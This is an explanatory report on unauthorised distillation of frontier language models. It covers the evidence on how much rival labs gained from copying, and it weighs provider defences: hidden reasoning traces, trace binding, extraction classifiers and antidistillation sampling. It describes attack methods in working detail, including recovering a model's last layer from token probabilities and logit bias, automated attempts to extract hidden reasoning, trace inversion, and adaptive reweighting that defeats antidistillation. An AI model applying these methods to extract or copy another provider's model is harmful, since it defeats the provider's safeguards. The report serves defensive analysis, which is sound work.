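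DeepSeek provided one of the clearest public measurements of how much ability a copy retains when it distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, compares their scores. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% and 49.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9% and 33.8%. On MATH, an easier mathematics test, even the smallest student scored 83.9%, compared with R1's 97.3%.

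DeepSeek's authorised distillation of its own model took about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek had free use of the model's reasoning, so an outside copier might do worse with the same number of exchanges. But the campaigns were much larger. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times as many as DeepSeek's examples.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated how many tokens the campaigns disclosed in February had collected. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot together would have collected 150 to 400 billion. Olmo 3's dataset of worked examples for post-training contained 20 billion, and Lambert thought a dataset ten times larger would be reasonable. He concluded that the two companies had enough data to improve their post-training meaningfully. He expected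 DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the count disclosed in February, to have a negligible effect on its next model. That judgement does not apply to the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek.

More data does not guarantee a better student. Lambert noted many cases in which adding a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a model worse, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He estimated that a post-training set of worked examples usually contains around a million prompts. A campaign of 151 million exchanges therefore probably included much besides the final examples, such as rejected answers and exchanges used for data cleaning and experiments.

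Epoch AI estimated the benefit of distillation as a saving in computing power. On MATH, the Qwen students matched models that had used at least hundreds of times as much pre-training compute, though on GPQA the advantage was only several-fold. Single tests like these overstate the benefit, because a student can be good at the tested skill and weak elsewhere. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI found weak evidence for a several-fold saving. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so the saving from distillation was at most sixfold.

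Epoch AI doubts that a several-fold saving from distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies in that position could still use distillation to narrow the gap, or to catch up in a few skills where the savings are larger.

Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help someone acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gave no scores or numbers of exchanges, so these findings support the other evidence but don't make it more precise.

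### How much rival models owe to distillation

The three US agencies make the strongest claim, that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development of AI models. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, similarly calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI. It cites Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 as evidence of a deliberate effort to distil frontier models' reasoning.

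Lambert disagrees, mainly because building a leading model now takes a large amount of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a company cannot replace them with answers bought from someone else, and producing them accounts for most of the computing cost. Lambert sees distillation as a way to seed reasoning behaviour before this stage, and he expects it to matter less as companies devote more of their effort to reinforcement learning.

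A developer at Zyphra, which itself distils other models, gave much the same account in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), writing that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and that the big gains in capability come from reinforcement learning. The developer argued that Chinese companies could pay human experts for comparable data, but that a model is far cheaper and easier to manage. An essay on Interconnected, an investor's blog, predicted that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent AI companies more than large technology firms with their own data.

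The agencies' inference from scale is weak. The number of exchanges shows how much effort a company put into collecting them, but a company may collect many simply because they are cheap. The sceptics' evidence is also incomplete. Lambert and the Zyphra developer know how models are generally trained, and Chinese companies' published research supports Lambert's view that these companies are good at reinforcement learning, but neither he nor the developer has observed the training runs in dispute.

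The two sides also differ more in emphasis than in substance, because a good starting point can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. Training on its own attempts will almost never find a success to reinforce. If imitating a teacher's solutions raises the rate to one in 20, the same training will find many. Nearly all of the later improvement would come from reinforcement learning, but it might not have happened without the distilled examples, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. This also suggests that distillation helps most when a company enters a new field. Lambert cites, as an example, a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead.

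It is hard to tell whether data from Claude Fable 5 contributed to Kimi K3. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect because it appeared too late in K3's development. In describing Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic mentions its Opus models but not Fable. The agencies may have unpublished information that the others lack.

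Comparisons between finished models do not resolve the dispute either. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Companies that depended on copying would stay slightly behind, but so would capable companies with less compute. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list other American contributions to Chinese models, including smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments. They consider distillation's influence plausibly significant, but a gap measured in months cannot show how much distillation contributed relative to the other factors.

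A copy can overtake the original in some field if the copy's developer adds good training. A White House memorandum in April said that covertly distilled models fall short of the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true and cited the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. When a copy does overtake the original, its success is evidence of its developer's further training but does not show how much the copy needed the original to get there.

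A direct test of how much the distilled data helped would be to train the same model with and without it and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models. Providers can count the exchanges that left their servers and distil their own models in-house to see what distillation can achieve, but they cannot see which exchanges a rival kept or what else it trained on.

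If Anthropic's account is right, the companies maintained thousands of accounts for months and built software to collect and clean the results, which suggests that they expected the data to be worth more than it cost. Proxy networks charge discounted prices, so the data need not have been worth very much to justify the cost.

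## Withholding reasoning and probabilities

The simplest way for a provider to make its API responses less useful to a copier is to return less information. Most providers now withhold the full reasoning trace and all or most of the token probabilities. Both contain information the final text lacks, and many customers don't need either.

### What probabilities reveal

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 5% of the time, a copier who sees only the chosen word would have to ask about 400 times to estimate that share with a typical error of about one percentage point. An API that returns token probabilities reveals the share in one query.

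Probabilities can also expose part of the model itself. The last layer of a typical language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but *h* numbers determine them all. Someone who collects complete sets of scores for more than *h* suitably varied prompts can therefore work out *h* by linear algebra. They can also recover *W*, up to a change of coordinates that leaves every output the same. Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two OpenAI models in 2024.

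No commercial API was known to return the scores of every possible token. Some APIs did return the log probabilities of the top few tokens, and also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a word out of a reply. OpenAI's API allowed changes of up to 100 points to as many as 300 tokens. A customer could raise a hidden token's score by a known amount so that it appeared among the top tokens, and then calculate its original score.

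OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack. A provider can block it by refusing requests that combine the two features, or by reporting the probabilities from before the customer's changes. Either way, customers can still use probabilities to judge how confident the model is.

Such restrictions protect the model's last layer much better than its abilities. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, the text of the teacher's solutions alone passed on nearly all of the teacher's gain in mathematics, so hiding every probability would have made little difference. Providers of reasoning models now put most of their effort into hiding the steps that lead to a result.

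### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

When 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, the remainder is 1. There are only five possible remainders, so a student model trained on the answer alone has little to learn from and may memorise it. A reasoning trace might show that 7 leaves a remainder of 2, that successive powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1 before the cycle repeats, and that 100 is a multiple of 4. The student can apply that method to other powers and divisors. A trace may also include checks and abandoned attempts, which a finished solution leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum ranks distillation that uses such reasoning among the most urgent forms of the problem.

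OpenAI has measured how much full reasoning traces add to summaries when training a student model, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, includes the scores. The teacher, a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, completed programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the reasoning summaries that users can see and the other on the exact traces. It then gave both students a light round of reinforcement learning.

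OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components. The reasoning budget in the table is a weighted count of the tokens a student could produce.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Reasoning budget | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
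| ExploitBench | before | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | after | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | after | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student trained on exact traces did better on both tests with the largest budget, before and after reinforcement learning, but the student trained on summaries did better with the small budget. Perhaps a student that imitates long traces uses up a small budget before it finishes, although these scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

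Reinforcement learning also made up for much of what the summaries lacked, raising the summary-trained student's score from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro. On both tests, that student ended with a higher score than the other student had before reinforcement learning. Hiding the traces would therefore hinder a copier that can do little further training more than one that can run its own reinforcement learning.

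OpenAI concluded that even traces of permitted work, if leaked in bulk, could teach a student model skills that apply well beyond the original tasks. The experiment covered one starting model and one field, and OpenAI plans to repeat it with other student models and training methods.

Anthropic made a similar comparison in software engineering. 许 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, solving about nine-tenths as many problems. Both companies' comparisons measure how much more a student learns from full traces than from summaries. Measuring how much it learns from summaries alone would also require its score before any distillation.

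### How providers keep traces hidden

The summaries that customers see in place of traces are much shorter. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter as long as the hidden trace. They could calculate the trace's length because the API reports the number of reasoning tokens billed.

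A summary is enough for many readers, but the model may need its full reasoning again. For example, when a customer's software sends back the results of a test, the model needs its earlier reasons for requesting the test. The provider can return the reasoning trace in encrypted form. The customer's software cannot read the trace but includes it in the next request, and the provider's servers decrypt it for the model. Copiers have bypassed the protections around encrypted traces, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw they used.

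The model can read its own reasoning trace, so it also has to avoid repeating it. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to obtain their reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. According to 日本時事新聞, the training also aims to keep the models willing to answer ordinary requests for an explanation. Someone who asks how to solve an equation, for example, should get a clear derivation but not a transcript of how the model found it.

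Training does not make a model refuse every time, so OpenAI adds classifiers, which are separate models that label text. One set checks incoming requests for extraction attempts, and another checks outgoing text for leaked reasoning. O'Shei explains that the output classifiers also scan tool-call arguments, which are the values the model passes to a program on the customer's side, such as search terms or the new contents of a file. Reasoning can leak into these arguments, and a check of the written reply alone would miss it.

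For GPT-6.2 models, the API also ties each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it, so the model can use the trace only in its original context. If the customer changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after the change. OpenAI also stops its older, less protected models from reading traces written by newer ones.

Anthropic has adopted similar rules. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history of Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, according to 许, and older Claude models cannot read newer models' traces. Only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting trace from Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that, in early results, the company's new methods reduced the data that distillers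 harvest by 90 to 99%. The controls also burden honest developers, who may edit a conversation for ordinary reasons or want to read a trace to see where an agent went wrong.

### OpenAI's extraction tests

In November 2026, OpenAI published tests of how well its controls work together. Six AI models acted as attackers, with only the information an outside user would have, and adapted their approach to the target's responses. The attacks targeted the reasoning behind either an earlier request or the current one.

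| Reasoning the attack sought | Success against GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Reasoning from earlier requests used to be easier to obtain than reasoning from the current request, but now it is harder. Binding may partly explain this, since it limits how a customer can reuse a stored trace but does not protect a trace the model is still writing. The tests cannot isolate binding's effect because OpenAI compared different models as well as different safeguards. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, and retesting that model would help separate the effect of the safeguards from differences between the models.

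Success rates this low could still matter at the scale of the known campaigns. Suppose a copier made 10 million attempts to obtain reasoning from the current request. At the rates OpenAI measured, about 2.3 million would have succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 90,000 against GPT-6.2 Astra. If each success produced a complete trace, the copier would still have about a ninth as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. But the copier would have to pay for more than 100 attempts per trace, instead of four or five, and the provider would have a good chance of noticing millions of failed attempts.

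OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and they measure resistance to the methods that six automated attackers found. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) describes them as internal evaluations that used automated red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks by software. The published rates are averages, so the best of the six attackers may have done better. A skilled person might find a method that works far more often, and could then use it repeatedly until the provider noticed.

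OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate either, meaning the share of legitimate requests that the new safeguards refuse. That rate would make the results more informative, because a filter that blocked every request would also stop every attack. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them whenever they update their defences.

### Removing the working from an answer

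Withholding reasoning from a copier helps only if the student model learns less without it. *DistillGuard*, from March 2026, tested this and compared the effect with other ways of changing a response. The teacher was the open model Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters), and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion). The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. *DistillGuard* applied each defence to the same stored answers and trained a new student on each result.

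There were nine defences:

- Paraphrasing, at three strengths, had another model reword each answer.
- Poisoning replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones.
- Reasoning removal returned only the final answer or, for programming tasks, only the code.
- Truncation cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Three benchmarks measured what the students had learned. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval+ has 164 Python programming tasks, and MT-Bench has 80 conversational questions, with another model scoring the answers from 1 to 10. The last column of the table shows how much each defence reduced the teacher's own scores, averaged over the three benchmarks, as an estimate of how much worse the service would be for legitimate users.

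| Defence | Student on MATH-500 | Student on HumanEval+ | Student on MT-Bench | Reduction in teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrasing, light | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Paraphrasing, moderate | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Paraphrasing, heavy | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Poisoning, 5% | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| Poisoning, 15% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
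| Poisoning, 30% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removal | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Truncation at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Truncation at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Only one of the 27 results shows a large effect. Removing the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. In every other case, the student kept at least 93% of its score with no defence. The mathematics score was slightly higher after heavy paraphrasing, and making 30% of the answers wrong lowered it by only 1.2 points. Poisoning steadily reduced the conversational score, but the largest drop was from 8.20 to 7.63.

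The student's coding performance held up under every defence. It passed 93.9% of the programming tasks with the reasoning removed and 91.5% with no defence, a difference of four tasks out of 164 that could easily be chance. The paper suggests that removing the reasoning has little effect on coding because a program contains the logic of its solution. A student can learn how to sort from a working sorting function without an explanation.

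The mathematics result is less reassuring for providers than it looks. The teacher's own score on MATH-500 dropped from 78.4% to 12.6% under the same defence. Deleting the working from a finished solution should not change the final answer, so the procedure may also have lost or damaged many answers, which could explain part of the student's decline. A commercial reasoning model works through the problem before it replies, and hiding that work does not make the reply less accurate. The teacher here also ran with its thinking mode off, so the text removed was the explanation that a customer would normally read.

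The student's 31.4% was also lower than its score before any distillation, so a copier who tested the student would discard the data. Zhang and colleagues measured the same base model at 71.2% on MATH-500, which is higher even than the 67.8% it scored after training on undefended answers. The two papers' testing procedures may differ, but the comparison suggests that this teacher could teach this student little mathematics even without the defence. If so, the experiment is better evidence that training on bare answers can harm a student than that hiding the reasoning protects an ability worth copying.

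The experiment used a passive copier, who asked each question only once. According to the paper, an adaptive copier could discard poisoned answers by running tests or using a mathematics solver. The copier could also have the student write its own reasoning and check the result against the teacher's final answers. The teacher and student came from the same model family, which may have made copying easier, and the student's own base model marked the conversational answers.

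### What customers still receive

A provider can hide a model's reasoning and probabilities, but it must still deliver the output the customer pays for, such as a complete program or translation. An agent's actions are also visible, because the customer's software must receive each command in readable form to carry it out. To fix a bug, for example, an agent may open a file, run a test, read the error and edit two lines. A student model can learn much of how to approach the job from that sequence, even without the reasoning between the steps.

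A copier can also use a short answer without the reasoning behind it. The remainder of 1 in the earlier example gives a student model little to imitate, but the copier can check the student's own attempts against it and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct ones. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also collected grades from Claude, and hiding Claude's reasoning would have left those grades visible.

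Copiers can also rebuild a version of the reasoning. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. Zhang and colleagues showed that copiers can produce a useful reconstruction without seeing the original. Their method, trace inversion, trains a model on openly available reasoning traces to write plausible working for a given question and answer, using the provider's summary of the reasoning if one is shown. The reconstruction does not have to match the original, because a student model can learn from any sound route to the answer.

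The researchers first tested how closely reconstructions matched real reasoning traces, using DeepSeek's R1 because its traces are public. The model that wrote the reconstructions had learned from a much weaker reasoning model. R1's traces averaged 6,131 tokens and the reconstructions averaged 4,972. Their wording overlapped by 52.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some overlap is inevitable between texts about the same problem, and an ordinary model, untrained for the task, scored 35.4 when asked to write out the working. Closer overlap does not prove that the reconstructed reasoning is correct, so the researchers relied mainly on how much a student model learned from it.

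They then applied the method to GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning traces. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 16.4% on MATH-500 when trained on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, and 52.4% when trained on reconstructed traces. In this case, the reconstructing model had learned from R1, itself a strong reasoner, so some of the improvement may have come from R1.

Another comparison controls for this better. Its example traces came from a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on the weak model's traces scored 19.7% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. A student trained on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs scored 31.6%. The weak model's reasoning alone did not produce that gain, so GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries probably contributed much of it.

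In some of the paper's experiments, student models learned more from reconstructed reasoning traces than from the real ones. Real traces can include backtracking and dead ends, while the reconstructions usually went straight to the answer. Hiding the real traces therefore does not always deprive a copier of the best training material.

Withdrawing the summaries as well would make reconstruction only somewhat harder. Without them, the overlap with R1's real traces fell from 52.8 to 49.0. Zhang and colleagues think this drop understates the summaries' value, because summaries help the reconstruction get individual steps right. But withdrawing them would remove customers' only view of the model's reasoning, and copiers could still work from the answers.

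OpenAI and Anthropic compared students trained on summaries, not reconstructed traces, so their results may overstate how well hiding a trace protects against a copier who adapts by reconstructing it. The students in the trace-inversion experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger student that already reasons well might gain less from reconstructed traces.

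## Changing answers so that they teach a copy less

When a provider hides a reasoning trace from copiers, its customers lose the trace too. Antidistillation is meant to avoid this by changing a model's outputs so that they stay useful to readers but teach a student model less. In principle, a provider could apply it to everything it has to deliver, including final answers. Altered outputs can also carry fingerprints that help the provider identify a copy later, but these do not weaken the copy.

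Keeping answers useful to readers conflicts with making them teach a student model less, because both receive the same text. A defence therefore has to find changes that matter to the student, which learns from every token, but not to the reader, who mostly wants the content. *DistillGuard* found that ordinary paraphrasing does little to hinder the student. Replacing some answers with wrong ones also does little.

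### Earlier defences for classifiers

A provider has more freedom to change the answers of an image classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the probabilities cat 0.90, fox 0.08 and truck 0.02. The provider could return cat 0.50, truck 0.45 and fox 0.05. The top label is still right, but a student model trained on these probabilities learns that cats look like trucks. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an early attempt, from 2021, to build a "nasty teacher", a model that students cannot learn from.

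A copier can get around altered probabilities by training on the top label alone. The provider then has to alter labels too, which gives customers wrong answers, and Xian and colleagues calculated how quickly the harm to customers outweighs the protection. Language models raise the same problem from the start. *Antidistillation is Cheap* points out that the only way to disrupt a copier who trains on text alone is to change the text, which customers also read.

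### Antidistillation sampling

The best-known method for text comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It intervenes each time the teacher chooses a token. The provider doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, a proxy student, to estimate what each possible next token would teach. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the proxy's errors on a set of problems, and calculate which small change to its parameters would increase those errors fastest.
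2. Save a second copy of the proxy with that change applied. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. For each token the teacher is about to write, run both copies and compare the probabilities they give to every candidate.
4. Make the teacher more likely to choose tokens that the worse copy favours, and less likely to choose tokens that the original proxy favours.

If the original proxy gives "therefore" a probability of 0.250 and the worse copy gives it 0.248, the method makes "therefore" less likely. Training the proxy on a token moves its parameters in the direction that makes that token more probable. If this direction partly coincides with the one that increases errors, training on the token does harm, and a move in the error-increasing direction must also make the token more probable. A higher probability in the worse copy thus marks a token that is harmful to train on, while a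 lower one, as with "therefore", marks a token that helps. One comparison of the two models covers the whole vocabulary, so the provider doesn't have to run a trial training step for every candidate token.

The comparison gives each token *x* an estimated harm Δ(*x*), which is the difference between the two copies' log probabilities divided by the size of the change in step 1. The sampler then chooses *x* with probability proportional to exp(log *p*(*x*)/*τ* + *λ*Δ(*x*)). Here *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for *x*, *τ* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and *λ* is the strength of the defence.

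Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and compared the method with raising the temperature, which also makes the teacher's outputs worse. Antidistillation sampling pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation while the teacher's own accuracy was still 70%. Raising the temperature had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

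Those accuracy figures count only final answers, and the text before them can be much worse. In one published sample, from a setting where the teacher solved 82% of problems, the trace reads almost normally apart from a stray "1000 minus 95". In another, from a setting where it solved 71%, the trace contains repetitions of the word "fiber", then a refusal to help with sales calculations, and then a correct solution. Dao and colleagues call it anti-distillation hacking when the answer stays correct but the reasoning becomes incoherent. A customer who wanted to check the reasoning would lose most of what the defence was supposed to preserve.

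The method is also slow because both copies of the proxy have to run for every token. In tests by three research groups, generation took 2.9 to 3.9 times as long as normal.

### The contest as a game

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes antidistillation as a two-player game. The provider first chooses how to alter the teacher's outputs, and the copier then chooses which of those outputs to emphasise in training. The training value *v*(*x*, *y*) is how much a student improves by training on output *y* in response to prompt *x*. The copier tries to maximise the average value of its training data, and the provider tries to make that maximum as low as possible.

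The model limits both players' choices using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions *p* and *q* is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*). It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The released outputs may diverge from the teacher's normal outputs by at most *ε*, which keeps the service useful. The copier's weighted training data may diverge from the released outputs by at most *ρ*. A passive copier has *ρ* = 0, and even an adaptive one cannot train on answers that the teacher never gave.

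Allouah and colleagues prove that each player's best response to a fixed opponent has a simple form:

- release ∝ reference × exp(−*λv*)
- training weight ∝ release × exp(*ηv*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the reference is the teacher's normal probability for the output. A larger *ε* permits a larger *λ*, and a larger *ρ* permits a larger *η*.

Suppose a teacher has three possible answers to a question, with the invented values in the table, and *λ* and *η* are both 1. The provider multiplies the three normal probabilities by e⁻², e⁻¹ and 1, which gives 0.068, 0.110 and 0.200. It then divides each result by their total, 0.378, to get the released probabilities. The copier multiplies the released probabilities by e², e and 1, then divides each result by the new total.

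| Answer | Training value | Normal probability | Released probability | Copier's training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Brief explanation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Right answer, muddled working | 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Average training value | – | 1.30 | 0.65 | 1.30 |

The defence halves the average training value, but the copier restores it completely, because the two exponential factors cancel whenever *η* equals *λ*. In this example the provider uses a budget of about 0.32, and the copier needs about 0.33 to undo the defence.

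Giving each full derivation more weight doesn't create new examples, so the copier still needs more answers to collect the same number. It now finds about 180 full derivations in 1,000 answers instead of 500, and would need about 2,800 answers to collect 500.

In practice, neither player knows *v* exactly. The provider must estimate it with a proxy, while the copier can measure it on the student it is training, which probably gives the copier an advantage. The formulas also assume that the opponent's choice is fixed. A provider that plans for reweighting in advance has a harder problem. Allouah and colleagues prove that a best strategy exists for it, but the defences they test use the simpler formula.

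Different estimates of *v* lead to different defences. If *v* is the benefit to the proxy of one small training step, the release formula gives the rule that antidistillation sampling approximates. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper estimate, *v* = log(teacher's probability) − log(proxy's probability). An output that is likely for the teacher but unlikely for the proxy probably contains something the proxy has yet to learn. With this estimate, the formula becomes:

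release ∝ teacher¹⁻*ᵞ* × proxy*ᵞ*

where *γ* takes the place of *λ*. They call the method Product-of-Experts, because it multiplies the predictions of two models. It needs only one ordinary run of the proxy for each token.

In the GSM8K test, *γ* was 0.65, so the small proxy influenced the wording more than the teacher did. This reduced the teacher's accuracy by less than six points on grade-school problems, which a model of the proxy's size can often solve. Accuracy could fall much further on work that only the teacher can do, because the rule would then suppress the outputs customers are paying for.

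### Passive and adaptive students

Allouah and colleagues compared the two defences using the same teacher, proxy and student models that Savani and colleagues used. They tested a passive student, which trained on all traces equally, and an adaptive student, which gave more weight to traces that moved its parameters in a direction that reduced its errors on separate validation problems.

| Test | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
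|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34.3% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39.3% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

Against antidistillation sampling, the adaptive student scored about 50% higher in relative terms than the passive one on both tests. Against Product-of-Experts, it scored 26% higher on GSM8K and 44% higher on MATH. Reweighting made almost no difference when there was no defence, so these gains came from undoing the defences.

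On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by five points and seemed to lower the student's by 23, but the adaptive student lost only five. Product-of-Experts lowered the teacher's accuracy by nearly six points and the student's by seven. The last two results are close to the one-for-one trade-off that Xian and colleagues derived for simple classifiers, although their theorem does not cover language models. The defences did somewhat better on MATH, where the teacher lost less than two points and the adaptive student about two, but those results varied more between runs.

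The adaptive student did more than discard gibberish. In a separate run, a simple filter that removed traces with long repetitions or characters from an unexpected script raised the passive student's accuracy by 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 points against Product-of-Experts. The adaptive student, trained without the filter, still scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher, respectively, than the passive student trained with it.

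Even the adaptive scores give only a lower bound on how much the defences leak, because the adaptive student only reweighted traces it already had. A capable copier could do that and also choose better prompts, ask again, rewrite the answers or continue training by other means. It should therefore do at least as well as the adaptive student, but we can't tell from this experiment how much better.

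Libon and colleagues found that when a copier could make twice as many requests as it had prompts, antidistillation sampling lost nearly all its advantage over ordinary random sampling at the three weakest settings they tested. At stronger settings, the teacher is less accurate, so honest customers have to repeat questions until they get a right answer. A copier who made only as many attempts as such a customer would need also recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. A provider would therefore struggle to stop the extra requests with a usage limit, because the limit would affect customers too.

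Further training can have the same effect. Javaheri and colleagues gave students reinforcement learning after distillation, as a company building a competitive model would. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the students were clearly worse than a student of the undefended teacher before reinforcement learning and almost level with it afterwards. They also outperformed a model that had reinforcement learning without distillation, so they had still learned something from the altered traces. Only the highest strength had a lasting effect, and a teacher that has lost 86% of its performance is useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would be too much for a provider to accept. Their students had only half a billion parameters each.

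### Cheaper ways to alter a trace

Dao and colleagues move most of the computation into training. They attach a small adapter to the teacher and train the adapter to shift the probabilities of plausible tokens towards the predictions of a proxy that they have deliberately made slightly worse. The training also penalises departures from the teacher's normal predictions. The provider doesn't need the proxy after training, and generation takes only 22% longer than normal. On GSM8K, with the teacher's accuracy at 79 to 80%, the student reached 47.7%, compared with 50.8% under antidistillation sampling.

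The traces were also more fluent, but a blind check of 50 traces from the adapted teacher found that 14 were not strictly valid. The check did not include traces from the original teacher, so the adapter may not have caused all of the flaws.

Trace rewriting edits a finished trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing 30 individual tokens had a limited effect, while rewriting the whole trace had a much larger one. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rewriting the whole trace reduced the student's accuracy to about 10%, close to random guessing. On GSM8K, it reduced a Llama student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%.

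These results are less impressive because, at least on the GSM8K dataset, the method mostly deleted the reasoning that customers would have received. Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. Nearly 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. A provider can remove the reasoning more simply by withholding it.

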